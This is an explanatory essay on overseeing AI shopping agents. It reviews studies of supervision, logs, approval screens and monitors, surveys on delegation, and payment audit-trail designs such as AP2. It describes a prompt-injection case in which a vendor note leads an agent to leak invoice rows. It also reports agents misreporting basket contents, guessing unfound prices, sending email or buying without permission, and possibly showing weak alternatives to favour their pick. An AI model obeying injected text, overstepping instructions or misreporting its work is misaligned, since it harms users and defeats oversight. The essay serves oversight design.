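Supervising an agent can protect people from manipulative websites, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or an extra item slipped into the basket. They asked 22 people to do eight tasks themselves and to watch recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites by clicking and typing, doing eight more. Participants could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

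Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in ten. Four tasks were tied at 100% avoidance, and in two the supervisors did worse. Averaged across the tasks, avoidance rose from 72% to about 85%. The paper reports no effect sizes, and each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

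Some of the gains were large. Only a third of people working alone changed a harmful default setting, while 80% avoided it when supervising an agent. But when a site made registration look compulsory, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Because the comparison is with people working alone, it does not show how much supervisors improved on what the agent would have done unsupervised.

The supervisors may have added very little. When Operator ran without a supervisor in an earlier part of the study, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervisors did worst in those five tasks, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. Even when an agent stops at the right moment, the person it asks may make the wrong decision.

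Supervisors often protected themselves by abandoning a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They could therefore avoid a manipulative design without noticing it. Participants reported no awareness of manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

The main drawback was that participants concentrated on the item the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." This is a serious limitation for purchases, because the buyer needs to compare the chosen product with the alternatives. Eight participants also described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions on the website, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

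### What a better log changes

A person who doesn't watch the agent work can read its log afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies of Magentic-UI, another agent that operates websites. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary log, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. They and the agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in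 the basket when there were two, and the participant believed the log.

The second study replaced the long log with a summary but kept the full log available. The summary took one of three forms: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation that linked its statements to screenshots, or a checklist that showed whether the answer met each requirement and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the checklist. The summaries covered different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

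For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with links to highlighted passages in the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

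| | Ordinary log | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The intervals are too wide to establish how large any of these effects are. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary log and the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting two more correct answers with the new interface.

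People's confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. With the ordinary log, people who accepted an answer were much surer when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases (4.71 when right and 4.82 when wrong), so a manager using it could no longer rely on a feeling of doubt to decide when to look again.

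The checklist's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly listed as met in the log still got a tick. "Meets standard: yes" has the same weakness, and adding a green tick would probably make it worse.

### What belongs in an approval request

Approval requests usually show only the next action, which may look harmless without the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice lines into a report. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user cannot tell from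 the request that sending the file would break their instruction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 assigned to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email, documents or procurement, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
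|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's instruction verbatim, a description of the exact action, and a single summary of what the action would do given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the summary showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen did not indicate whether this was forbidden. Each statement was linked to the recorded events behind it.

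Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it better may have reduced forbidden approvals further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, the rearrangement made no difference, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either version of the log.

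Better screens also made people refuse more legitimate actions, which matters when bad purchases are rare. Suppose an organisation reviews 1,000 purchases, 20 of them bad, and its reviewers behave like these volunteers. With the short description, they would stop nine bad purchases and refuse about 82 good ones. With the last screen, they would stop about 15 bad purchases and refuse about 139 good ones, while spending nearly five more hours on review. The last screen is worth using if a bad purchase could harm a patient, but not if it costs $15 to return. Real reviewers would probably also become less suspicious if they saw one bad request in 50 instead of one in two.

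### Can a summary show whether the search was good?

Even an excellent approval screen shows the manager only the end of the agent's search. The manager could confirm every fact about the recommended gloves and never learn that the agent had discarded a better vendor. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study could check individual facts but said "I can't really check that" about whether the agent's search was complete.

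One response is to show the manager some of the rejected offers. Several participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted more say in the choice, and one asked for the top three options. Seeing other offers helps if the manager would weigh price against delivery differently from the agent, but an agent that chooses which rejected offers to show can make its recommendation look good by showing weak alternatives. Ordinary software should select them instead, for example by picking the cheapest rejected offer and a few others at random.

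A few random offers reveal little about a single purchase. If the agent wrongly rejected 4 of 40 offers, a random sample of three would include at least one of those four about 28% of the time. Over ten such purchases, the chance of seeing at least one wrongly rejected offer rises to about 96%, provided the manager looks at the offers and can recognise a good one. Rejected offers also exclude any vendor that the agent never found.

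Linking each claim to its source makes facts easier to check, but people still have to follow the links. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants had links to the log, screenshots and websites and still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. They tended to check whatever was easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. A link to the vendor's own page can also give a weak claim undeserved authority. The approval screen should name whoever made the claim and show the most important evidence directly.

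Marking what the agent did not check is more promising. One participant in the second study preferred the checklist because only it showed what the agent seemed unable to find. But an agent that wrongly believes it has checked a certificate won't mark it as unchecked, so the marks should come from a separate record of the pages and registers that the agent opened. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that works from such a record and reports "unknown" separately from "violation". It detected 107 of 120 forbidden actions, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. With a complete record, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when part of the record was missing.

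None of these changes tests the search itself. To test it, a person or a different model has to search again without seeing the first shortlist. They should start from the clinic's original request, because the agent's criteria may already contain the mistake.

A second search can even give a rough estimate of what both searches missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking the first catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the agent finds 12 suitable vendors, the reviewer finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated number of suitable vendors is

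12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the searches found 16, so there are about four that neither found. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both rely on the same search engine, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

A fresh search takes roughly as much work as the first, so running one for every box of gloves makes little sense. The clinic could request one when it chooses a new vendor, and occasionally for repeat purchases. The objection is therefore largely right about ordinary approval. A manager who approves a single order from one screen can judge the offer, but overseeing the search requires repeated checks of this kind.

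### An approval screen for the gloves

Suppose the agent has found a new vendor offering gloves called NX-20 Light. The manager could see something like this.

| Part of the screen | Contents |
|---|---|
| Original request | The manager's instruction, word for word |
| Needs attention | The certificate covers NX-20; this offer is for NX-20 Light |
| What approval will do | Order 200 boxes of NX-20 Light and pay this vendor $1,440 today |
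| Certificate | Its number, standard, product, holder and expiry date beside the entry that software retrieved from the issuer's register |
| Delivery | Vendor promises dispatch within six days; arrival date unknown; clinic needs the gloves within ten |
| Stock | Vendor's claim only |
| Authorised distributor | Not confirmed; the manufacturer has not replied |
| If something goes wrong | Unopened boxes returnable for 30 days; no free cancellation after payment |
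| Other offers | The last order at $7.60 a box, the cheapest rejected offer, and one rejected offer chosen at random |
| Search | Nine shops searched; two others blocked the agent |
| Choices | Approve, refuse, request another check, or pass to a nurse |

The disagreement over the certificate is near the top because a tired manager may not read further. The return terms are included because *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show whether the action can be undone. There are no green ticks, and no button is selected in advance. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting. This manager needs one too, because the sensible response is to ask the vendor for a certificate that covers NX-20 Light.

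The reviewer also needs time and skill, which the screen cannot supply. The agent should send the request while the clinic still has several weeks of gloves, and a nurse should answer it if the manager doesn't know whether the Light version matters. The clinic can also test the arrangement by sending through a few mock orders that each contain a fault, with payment disabled. If the manager approves half of them, the clinic should not count the manager's approval as a reliable check, even if every real order so far has turned out well.

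## Where buyers still want a person's judgement

A manager who approves half the faulty orders in a test is a poor check on a software agent, but a clinic may still want a manager to approve new vendors. Surveys often fail to distinguish four possible reasons for this. If the clinic is buying gloves, for example, the manager may feel sure about the choice, be right about it, be able to justify it to colleagues, or be accountable if the gloves tear.

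Being sure of a purchase, being right about it, being able to justify it and being accountable for it can easily occur separately. A clinic manager choosing gloves may feel sure only because the salesperson was charming, or may choose well by luck and have no reasons to give the nurses who preferred the old ones. A manager with three quotations and a valid certificate on file could defend a choice that turned out badly. The clinic's owner may have to answer for gloves they never saw.

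Being right is the only one of the four that software could clearly manage alone. Confidence is something a person feels, but a chatbot can inspire it as well as a colleague can. A good record can supply reasons for a choice, although colleagues still have to accept them. Only a person or an organisation can take responsibility, because software has no money to pay damages and no job to lose.

### What business buyers told Gartner

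The research company Gartner surveyed 645 business buyers in August and September 2025. In May 2026, it reported that 69% of them preferred to check insights from AI with a sales representative (Gartner, 2026). Gartner (2026) also compared representatives directly with generative AI in a separate announcement that day.

| What buyers said about the help they received | Representatives' lead over generative AI |
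|---|---|
| It understood their needs | 39 percentage points |
| It made them confident in the decision | 32 points |
| It helped them reach the next step of the purchase | 28 points |
| It helped them quantify the benefits | 21 points |

Yet 67% of the buyers preferred to buy without a sales representative, and 70% preferred a completely digital, self-service purchase. 51% said generative AI was more likely to mislead them, and 49% said a representative was.

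If the 69% and the 67% describe the same group of buyers, at least 36% gave both answers. Buyers used an average of seven sources of information, and many probably wanted to do the research alone and then call somebody at a few difficult moments, which would make the two answers compatible. Representatives were the most important source when buyers were researching the problem, choosing a supplier and winning internal support for it, and finalising the purchase.

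The even split suggests that perceived honesty is not why buyers consult representatives. Two unreliable sources can be useful together if they are wrong about different things. A representative will gladly correct a chatbot that wrongly says a product lacks a feature, but has less reason to correct one that claims a feature the product doesn't have. Checking with the vendor therefore works best for catching mistakes that would lose the vendor a sale.

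### Does the survey show that people are necessary?

The survey is decent evidence of what buyers wanted in 2025, but much weaker evidence that a good purchase needs a person. Buyers who get reassurance from a sales representative are getting it from someone who works for the vendor, whose claims they are trying to check. Gartner presented the findings at a conference for sales leaders and advised them on where their staff could add the most value.

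Only 45% of the buyers had used generative AI, mainly to gather information about vendors and products. Part of the representatives' lead may reflect how few buyers had used AI, unless Gartner compared only people who had used both AI and representatives. The survey also predates current agents, so it provides little evidence of how buyers would feel about an agent that had looked up a certificate in the issuer's register and shown them the entry.

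In March, Gartner (2026) reported that confident buyers were twice as likely as unconfident ones to report a high-quality deal. But the same people rated both their confidence and the deal, and someone who feels sure of a decision will probably speak well of it.

Confidence can also make people spend more. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), a consumer survey by the consulting company Accenture, found that 26% of people who used generative AI at least weekly had bought a more expensive item because AI made them more confident. Some of them may have got a better product, but their confidence isn't evidence that they did.

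Researchers can measure confidence and accuracy separately when they know the right answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of a difficult task right alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's prediction. Explanations of the prediction did not improve accuracy further, although their confidence had risen. Participants would have done far better by copying the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

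*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes people relying too much on bad advice, the opposite of the other experiment, in which they made too little use of good advice. Some participants could consult an AI that was usually wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, they answered more questions than people without access to it, got fewer right and were far more confident.

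Asking several models doesn't solve this. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), unanimous advice from a panel of three or five AIs made people more confident, while a single dissenting AI made them less confident. On one task, average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when the panel agreed and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when it didn't. A buyer who consults three models about a glove vendor may therefore feel more confident than the models' agreement justifies.

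### When a person makes the decision more accurate

Suppose a person and an AI independently decide whether to accept an offer, and a second person decides if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how often this arrangement reaches the right answer. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the final decision is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

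The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases in which either the first person or the AI is wrong and the second person picks the right side.

If the AI and both people are each right 80% of the time, the arrangement is right about 90% of the time. If the AI improves to 97% and the people do not, the result is 95%, so the clinic would do better to leave the decision to the AI. Rearranging the formula shows that the two people improve on the AI only while

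a < h² / [h² + (1 − h)²].

People who are right 70% of the time stop helping once the AI is right more than 84% of the time. The limit is 94% for people who are right 80% of the time, and about 99% for those who are right 90% of the time. People who can only guess make the results worse whenever the AI does better than a coin toss. A manager who is asked whether the gloves meet the standard, without being shown any evidence, is close to guessing.

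The formula assumes that the people and the AI make independent mistakes and that every mistake matters equally. But the clinic would much rather refuse good gloves than accept bad ones. Suppose the agent misses 3% of bad vendors, the manager misses half of them, and the clinic buys only if both accept. If their mistakes are independent, only 1.5% of bad vendors get through. Even a mediocre reviewer can be worth giving a veto, provided the clinic can accept turning away some good vendors.

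### Colleagues, peers and independent experts

Buyers trust their colleagues and existing vendors more than they trust salespeople. In Forrester's *B2B Buyers Rate Their Most Trusted Information Sources*, 82% of business buyers trusted colleagues and managers in their own organisation, and 79% trusted vendors they already worked with. Independent experts, including industry peers and analysts, scored between 66% and 72%, and vendors' salespeople scored lower. Some of the buyers in Gartner's 69% may have had a familiar supplier in mind rather than a salesperson they didn't know.

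Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* draws on a 2025 survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers. The buyers checked information from AI with peers, product experts and analysts, and Forrester describes their aim as "making decisions that they can defend". The average purchase involved 13 people inside the company and nine outside it.

Large groups seem to help buyers both make the right decision and defend it. Forrester (2026) reported that 94% of buyers in groups of six or more saw clear benefits. Broader perspectives and shared checking could make a decision more accurate, while a better chance of securing budget and approval helps to get it through the organisation. The survey does not show how much of the value came from better decisions and how much from easier approval.

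Buyers can use a trial to test a product without relying on anybody's opinion of it. More than 60% of the buyers in Forrester's survey used one, as did 78% of those making purchases of $10 million or more. Only a little over a third planned to move to a full paid version with the same provider. Some of the others may have been undecided, but trials evidently do more than confirm choices buyers have already made.

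Other surveys also find that buyers check AI's answers, but they differ on whom buyers turn to. HG Insights (2026) describes a survey of 1,862 buyers by TrustRadius, which publishes software reviews. In it, 94% of buyers fact-checked information from AI, 74% read customer reviews and 53% spoke to a peer. Ipsos' *2026 B2B Buyer Journey* (2026), which draws on 288 business decision-makers from the research company's own panels, concludes that buyers are becoming more independent but that strong relationships still close sales. This is similar to what Gartner reports. However, a relationship that closes a sale helps the vendor and may not help the buyer.

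In *The Trust Advantage*, an Ipsos study with LinkedIn, 86% of business buyers said a seller's expertise creates trust, but only 45% called the sellers they met trustworthy. If expertise is what buyers value, an agent that knew the product thoroughly might supply much of it.

Publishers of such surveys tend to find a need for what they sell. Gartner advises sales departments, Forrester employs industry analysts, TrustRadius publishes reviews and LinkedIn sells tools to salespeople. Their shared finding that buyers want a second source therefore deserves more weight than any one publisher's finding about which source buyers want. Even basic figures vary widely. Gartner found that 45% of buyers had used generative AI, while Forrester found that 94% had used AI of some kind.

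### How far consumers would delegate

The largest survey of consumers is Accenture's, which 25,590 people in 16 countries answered in January 2026. In it, Wright and colleagues found that 74% would let an agent carry out specific tasks, such as reordering a product or negotiating a deal. Far fewer would let it decide what to buy, and only 9% would let it complete purchases by itself.

Other surveys produced very different numbers. Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers whether they would let AI decide what to buy. Retail Dive describes a survey by the marketing firm RTB House on purchases with and without a right of return, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports one from the Croud Consumer Index.

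| What the agent could do | Who answered | Share who would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out specific tasks | 25,590 people in 16 countries | 74% |
| Choose within limits, with approval before payment | The same people | 32% |
| Choose and pay within limits | The same people | 9% |
| Decide a purchase, in the categories where people were most willing | 322 US consumers | 11% |
| Buy within a $250 budget, with a right to return the item within seven days | US millennials | 42% |
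| Buy within a $250 budget, without that right | US millennials | About a third |
| Buy something without approval of that transaction | More than 2,000 US consumers | 69% |

Most of the gap between 9% and 69% probably comes from differences in the questions asked. Someone who would let an agent reorder only toothpaste can say yes to the question that produced the 69% figure, but may refuse to hand over "purchasing" in general. The details of a purchase also matter. The annotators recruited by Shimizu and colleagues, who could see the price and return terms, allowed about 41% of the most favourable purchases.

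Accenture's report opens with a figure more favorable to agents, that 74% would rather rely on an AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. This is compatible with the 9%, because the 74% only compares an agent with a best friend, and many people wouldn't let their best friend shop for them.

The type of purchase mattered less than the step the agent would take. For recurring services such as insurance and utilities, 12.5% of participants would let an agent buy on its own, and no more than 8.6% would for any other type. Wright and colleagues think people hand over what feels like a chore and keep the choices that mean something to them. One participant from Hong Kong was happy for an agent to buy detergent, rice and even plane tickets, but wanted to choose the hotel room and the seat.

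### What people keep when an agent could do everything

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered nine of 45 everyday situations, which included travel booking, personal finance and emotional support. In 15% of the answers, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none of it. Travel was the area they most wanted to automate and emotional support the least.

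In Accenture's survey, by contrast, travel was one of the areas where willingness fell most steeply as the agent gained autonomy. The results may differ because travel was being compared with different things. Booking a hotel seems like a chore next to a conversation about grief, but enjoyable next to arranging an electricity contract.

Trust had the strongest link with willingness to delegate. People who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted it to do about half a point more of the task. Worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling had a much weaker link with wanting the AI to do less. People may therefore delegate considerably more if better agents earn more trust. However, these correlations come from imagined situations, and most participants already used AI often.

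Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Yet participants explicitly asked for review, approval or the power to override in only 8.8% of 2,156 written answers. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so others may have taken approval for granted.

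A small experiment in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) shows more clearly when people want to approve an agent's actions. Twenty computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can search files and send email, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
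| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email itself adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", regret that the agent acted at all rather than that it acted badly. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused for a review.

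Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want approval most when an action is irreversible and other people can see it. Choosing the wrong assignment file would have been more serious than sending a clumsy email, but the agent only recommended a file and left the submission to the student. They acknowledge that the tasks differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. The email task also had the lowest success rating, which may explain some of the distrust.

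Nobody in the experiment bought anything. An order is like the email in that it reaches someone outside and commits the buyer, but a buyer can often undo an order. This may be why more millennials in the RTB House survey would let an agent buy if they could return the item.

### Would better agents remove the need for a person?

The argument for keeping a person in a purchase usually has five premises, and improvements in agents would affect them very differently.

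Buyers have preferences that they never state. Better agents can learn many of these from past orders or by asking, so the need for a person's judgement should shrink. But telling an agent more can also reveal more to sellers. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You*, sellers could use what the agent said to work out almost exactly how much a buyer would pay, even though the agent never disclosed the amount. Instructions to the agent could not prevent this, because the clues came from the description of the buyer that the agent needed to shop well.

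Some preferences also form only when the buyer sees the options. The traveller from Hong Kong may not know how much a sea view matters until one hotel has it and another has a better bed. Other preferences conflict with what people actually buy. In Accenture's survey, 63% wanted agents to shop for their "idealized self", which might mean buying more vegetables than they usually do. Only the buyer can decide whether the agent should follow that ideal or their usual habits, though a standing instruction could settle this for most purchases. A more capable agent also gives people who enjoy choosing no reason to stop.

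Nobody can check some claims in advance, such as a vendor's promise to support a product for ten years. That is a poor argument for human judgement, because a person can't check the promise either. Trials, warranties and small first orders protect the buyer better. The buyer still has to decide how much risk to accept, but can do that before the agent starts.

Large, irreversible purchases give a stronger reason to keep a person, even if the agent is very good. Suppose a hospital is buying a $2 million scanner that it can't return. A review costs $5,000 of staff time and catches half of all mistakes, and a mistake would waste the whole price. By the earlier rule for when to ask, the review pays for itself unless the agent is wrong less than once in

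0.50 × $2,000,000 / $5,000 = 200 purchases.

A future agent may well be that reliable, but the hospital would need about 600 test purchases without a mistake to be 95% confident of it. It could easily run that many trials with gloves, but it would struggle to invent 600 realistic scanner purchases, each with different building work, service contracts and doctors' requirements. The hospital could therefore still need human review after the agent had stopped making mistakes, because it would have no good way of knowing that they had stopped.

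Agreement among colleagues depends even less on the agent's accuracy. An agent can compare the options, answer objections and write a separate summary for each department. But if the nurses want thicker gloves and the bookkeeper wants cheaper ones, more accurate information about gloves won't settle whose wishes count for more. People who have to use or pay for a purchase may also resist it if nobody consulted them. This is a reason to involve colleagues, but gives little reason to involve the vendor's sales representative, and it doesn't apply to people buying only for themselves.

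The last premise is that even if better agents make fewer mistakes, someone must still take responsibility for those they do make, regardless of who is legally required to pay. According to Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, consumers expect the AI platform to take responsibility for a mistaken purchase but are not confident that anyone will protect them.

But a person can be responsible for orders without approving each one. A finance director answers for thousands of invoices without reading them all, and the clinic's owner could answer for everything the agent buys within its limits. Making someone responsible may also improve the checking. In the experiment with the mostly wrong AI, people relied on it less and answered more accurately when the researchers rewarded accuracy. Those people could ignore the AI and think again. A manager who must answer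 for a certificate that isn't shown on the screen has the same incentive to be careful but can't act on it.

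## Records that show what the buyer authorised

It is fair to hold a manager responsible for an agent's purchases only if someone can later establish what the manager told the agent to do. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes how that can fail. A shopper asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. When the shopper disputes the charge, the retailer can show that the order came through the shopper's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

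An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct the buyer's instruction, the agent's actions and the payment.

### Why a valid login does not settle the dispute

Many websites let software act for a customer through OAuth, a standard way to give an app access to an account without sharing the password. The customer approves the app once, and the app receives an access token, a string of characters that it presents whenever it uses the account.

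In the shirt example, the shopper may have approved the agent weeks earlier and allowed it to check out. The token still works on the day of the search, so the retailer accepts the order. The instruction not to buy exists only in the agent provider's system, where the retailer can't see it. The token proves that the agent had technical access but doesn't settle the dispute over whether the shopper permitted this purchase.

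Keeping more records wouldn't help much if each company labels the same purchase differently. In doctoral research, Luitel followed organisations through years of data-breach records and found that an organisation's history split into disconnected records whenever its identifier changed. The records of an agent's purchase can become disconnected in the same way. The retailer may know which company provides the agent but not which agent placed the order, and the payment service may identify the shopper by a different number.

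### Five requirements for an audit trail

Luitel sets out five requirements for resolving such a dispute. The first is a record that links the shopper's account, the particular agent and the task. The agent provider signs this record so that the retailer and the payment service can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it.

The record also needs to include limits on the task that software can enforce. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes, but not to buy anything or authorise another agent to buy. The shopper approves these limits before the agent starts. The provider keeps the original request with the limits, so an investigator can check whether the provider translated the request correctly.

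Next, every company has to file its records under the same task reference, a random code for this one job. Engineers already use similar codes to follow a request through several computer systems. The reference shows which records belong together but gives the agent no authority to buy anything.

The fourth requirement is a check before each action. At checkout, the retailer compares the order with the signed limits and refuses to sell the shirt, even though the access token would have allowed the sale. Without this check, people could only use the other records to explain the unwanted purchase afterwards.

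Finally, outsiders must be able to detect whether a company has altered its records. A common method uses a hash, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes completely if even one character changes. Each entry in a log gets a hash that also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. If a vendor later changes entry 12 from "180 boxes" to "200 boxes", h₁₂ no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The vendor could recompute them all, so somebody else needs to hold a recent hash for comparison. Even then, the chain can't reveal an event that the vendor never recorded.

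With all five in place, the shopper could receive a plain-language receipt showing that the agent searched three shops and attempted a purchase, which the retailer blocked. Official standards for this are not close to ready. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but proposed starting with agents inside organisations and leaving for later those from untrusted outside sources, which include an agent buying a shirt from an unrelated retailer.

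### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already covers parts of this list. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a buyer authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that works to replace passwords with passkeys. The association announced the contribution on 28 April, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

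Descriptions of AP2 from its launch, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, refer to intent, cart and payment mandates. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the vendor. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Either can be "closed", meaning it applies to one finished order, or "open", meaning it contains conditions for an order the agent has yet to find.

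The designers of AP2 treat every agent as a potential attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. The buyer approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model, such as one in a wallet app.

Suppose the clinic's agent has filled a basket with 200 boxes of gloves for $1,440, and the manager is available to approve the order. Under the process in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the vendor signs a file that describes the basket. The agent then drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. The trusted surface displays both to the manager and signs them once the manager approves, for instance with a fingerprint. Each mandate contains the hash of the vendor's file, so nobody can attach the manager's approval to a different basket.

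The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that supplies the payment method, such as a digital wallet, which checks the mandate and issues a payment token for this order. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the vendor, which confirms that the hash matches the current basket. The vendor's payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same basket before taking the money. The vendor then signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment. If the vendor raised the price to $1,500 after the manager's approval, the hash would no longer match and the order should fail.

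If the manager will be away, they approve open mandates, which contain the conditions for the order and the agent's public key. When the agent finds an order that meets the conditions, it signs closed mandates with the matching private key and presents the open and closed mandates together. The vendor and the wallet can then confirm that this agent may use the manager's mandates and that the order meets the conditions. Open mandates should expire as soon as the task allows, and those in the documentation's worked example last an hour.

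### Conditions that a mandate can and cannot carry

The clinic would want more conditions on an unattended order than AP2 currently defines. The table compares the clinic's conditions with the standard ones in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

| The clinic's condition | Standard condition in AP2? | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only from vendors on a list | Yes | Vendor, wallet and payment processor |
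| Buy 200 boxes of certain products | Yes, by product number | Vendor |
| Pay no more than $1,600 in total | Yes | Wallet and payment processor |
| Pay before the end of the month | Yes | Wallet and payment processor |
| Gloves must meet the standard | No | Nobody |
| Gloves must arrive within ten days | No | Nobody |
| Unopened boxes must be returnable | No | Nobody |

The last three matter most to the clinic, and its agent would have to judge them before choosing a product number. A similar problem arises in one of the documentation's own examples, in which a buyer wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard conditions can enforce the price limit, but the agent has to decide which tickets count as near the stage.

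Developers can add conditions to AP2 if they define exactly how software should evaluate them. If a vendor's software doesn't recognise a condition, the vendor must treat the order as failing it, but can then ask the buyer to approve the order directly. This is safe, but if few vendors supported a "returnable only" condition, the manager would still have to approve most orders.

Another weakness is that only the vendor has to check whether the gloves fit the manager's mandate, and the vendor profits from selling them. The wallet and payment processor check only the money. A dishonest vendor could skip the check, but anyone who later obtained the signed mandates could do it and show that the order broke the conditions.

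AP2 would have helped in the shirt example. The shopper never agreed to a purchase, so there would have been no mandate, and a retailer that follows AP2 must not complete the checkout without one. But a retailer that hasn't adopted AP2 could still accept the old access token and charge a saved card.

### What card networks record

Mastercard bars agents from paying with cards that customers have saved with a retailer, even if the agent has logged in. The agent must supply a special payment token instead. Mastercard's guide for merchants, *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, explains that if an agent used a saved card, the card's issuer would not know an agent had made the payment and could not apply suitable checks. The rule works only if the retailer can tell that an agent has logged in, and the guide acknowledges that agents can be mistaken for human visitors.

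An approved agent also sends the retailer an identity token signed by Mastercard. A one-time number ties the token to one request, so a thief can't reuse it. The retailer learns whom the agent represents, but not what that person asked the agent to do.

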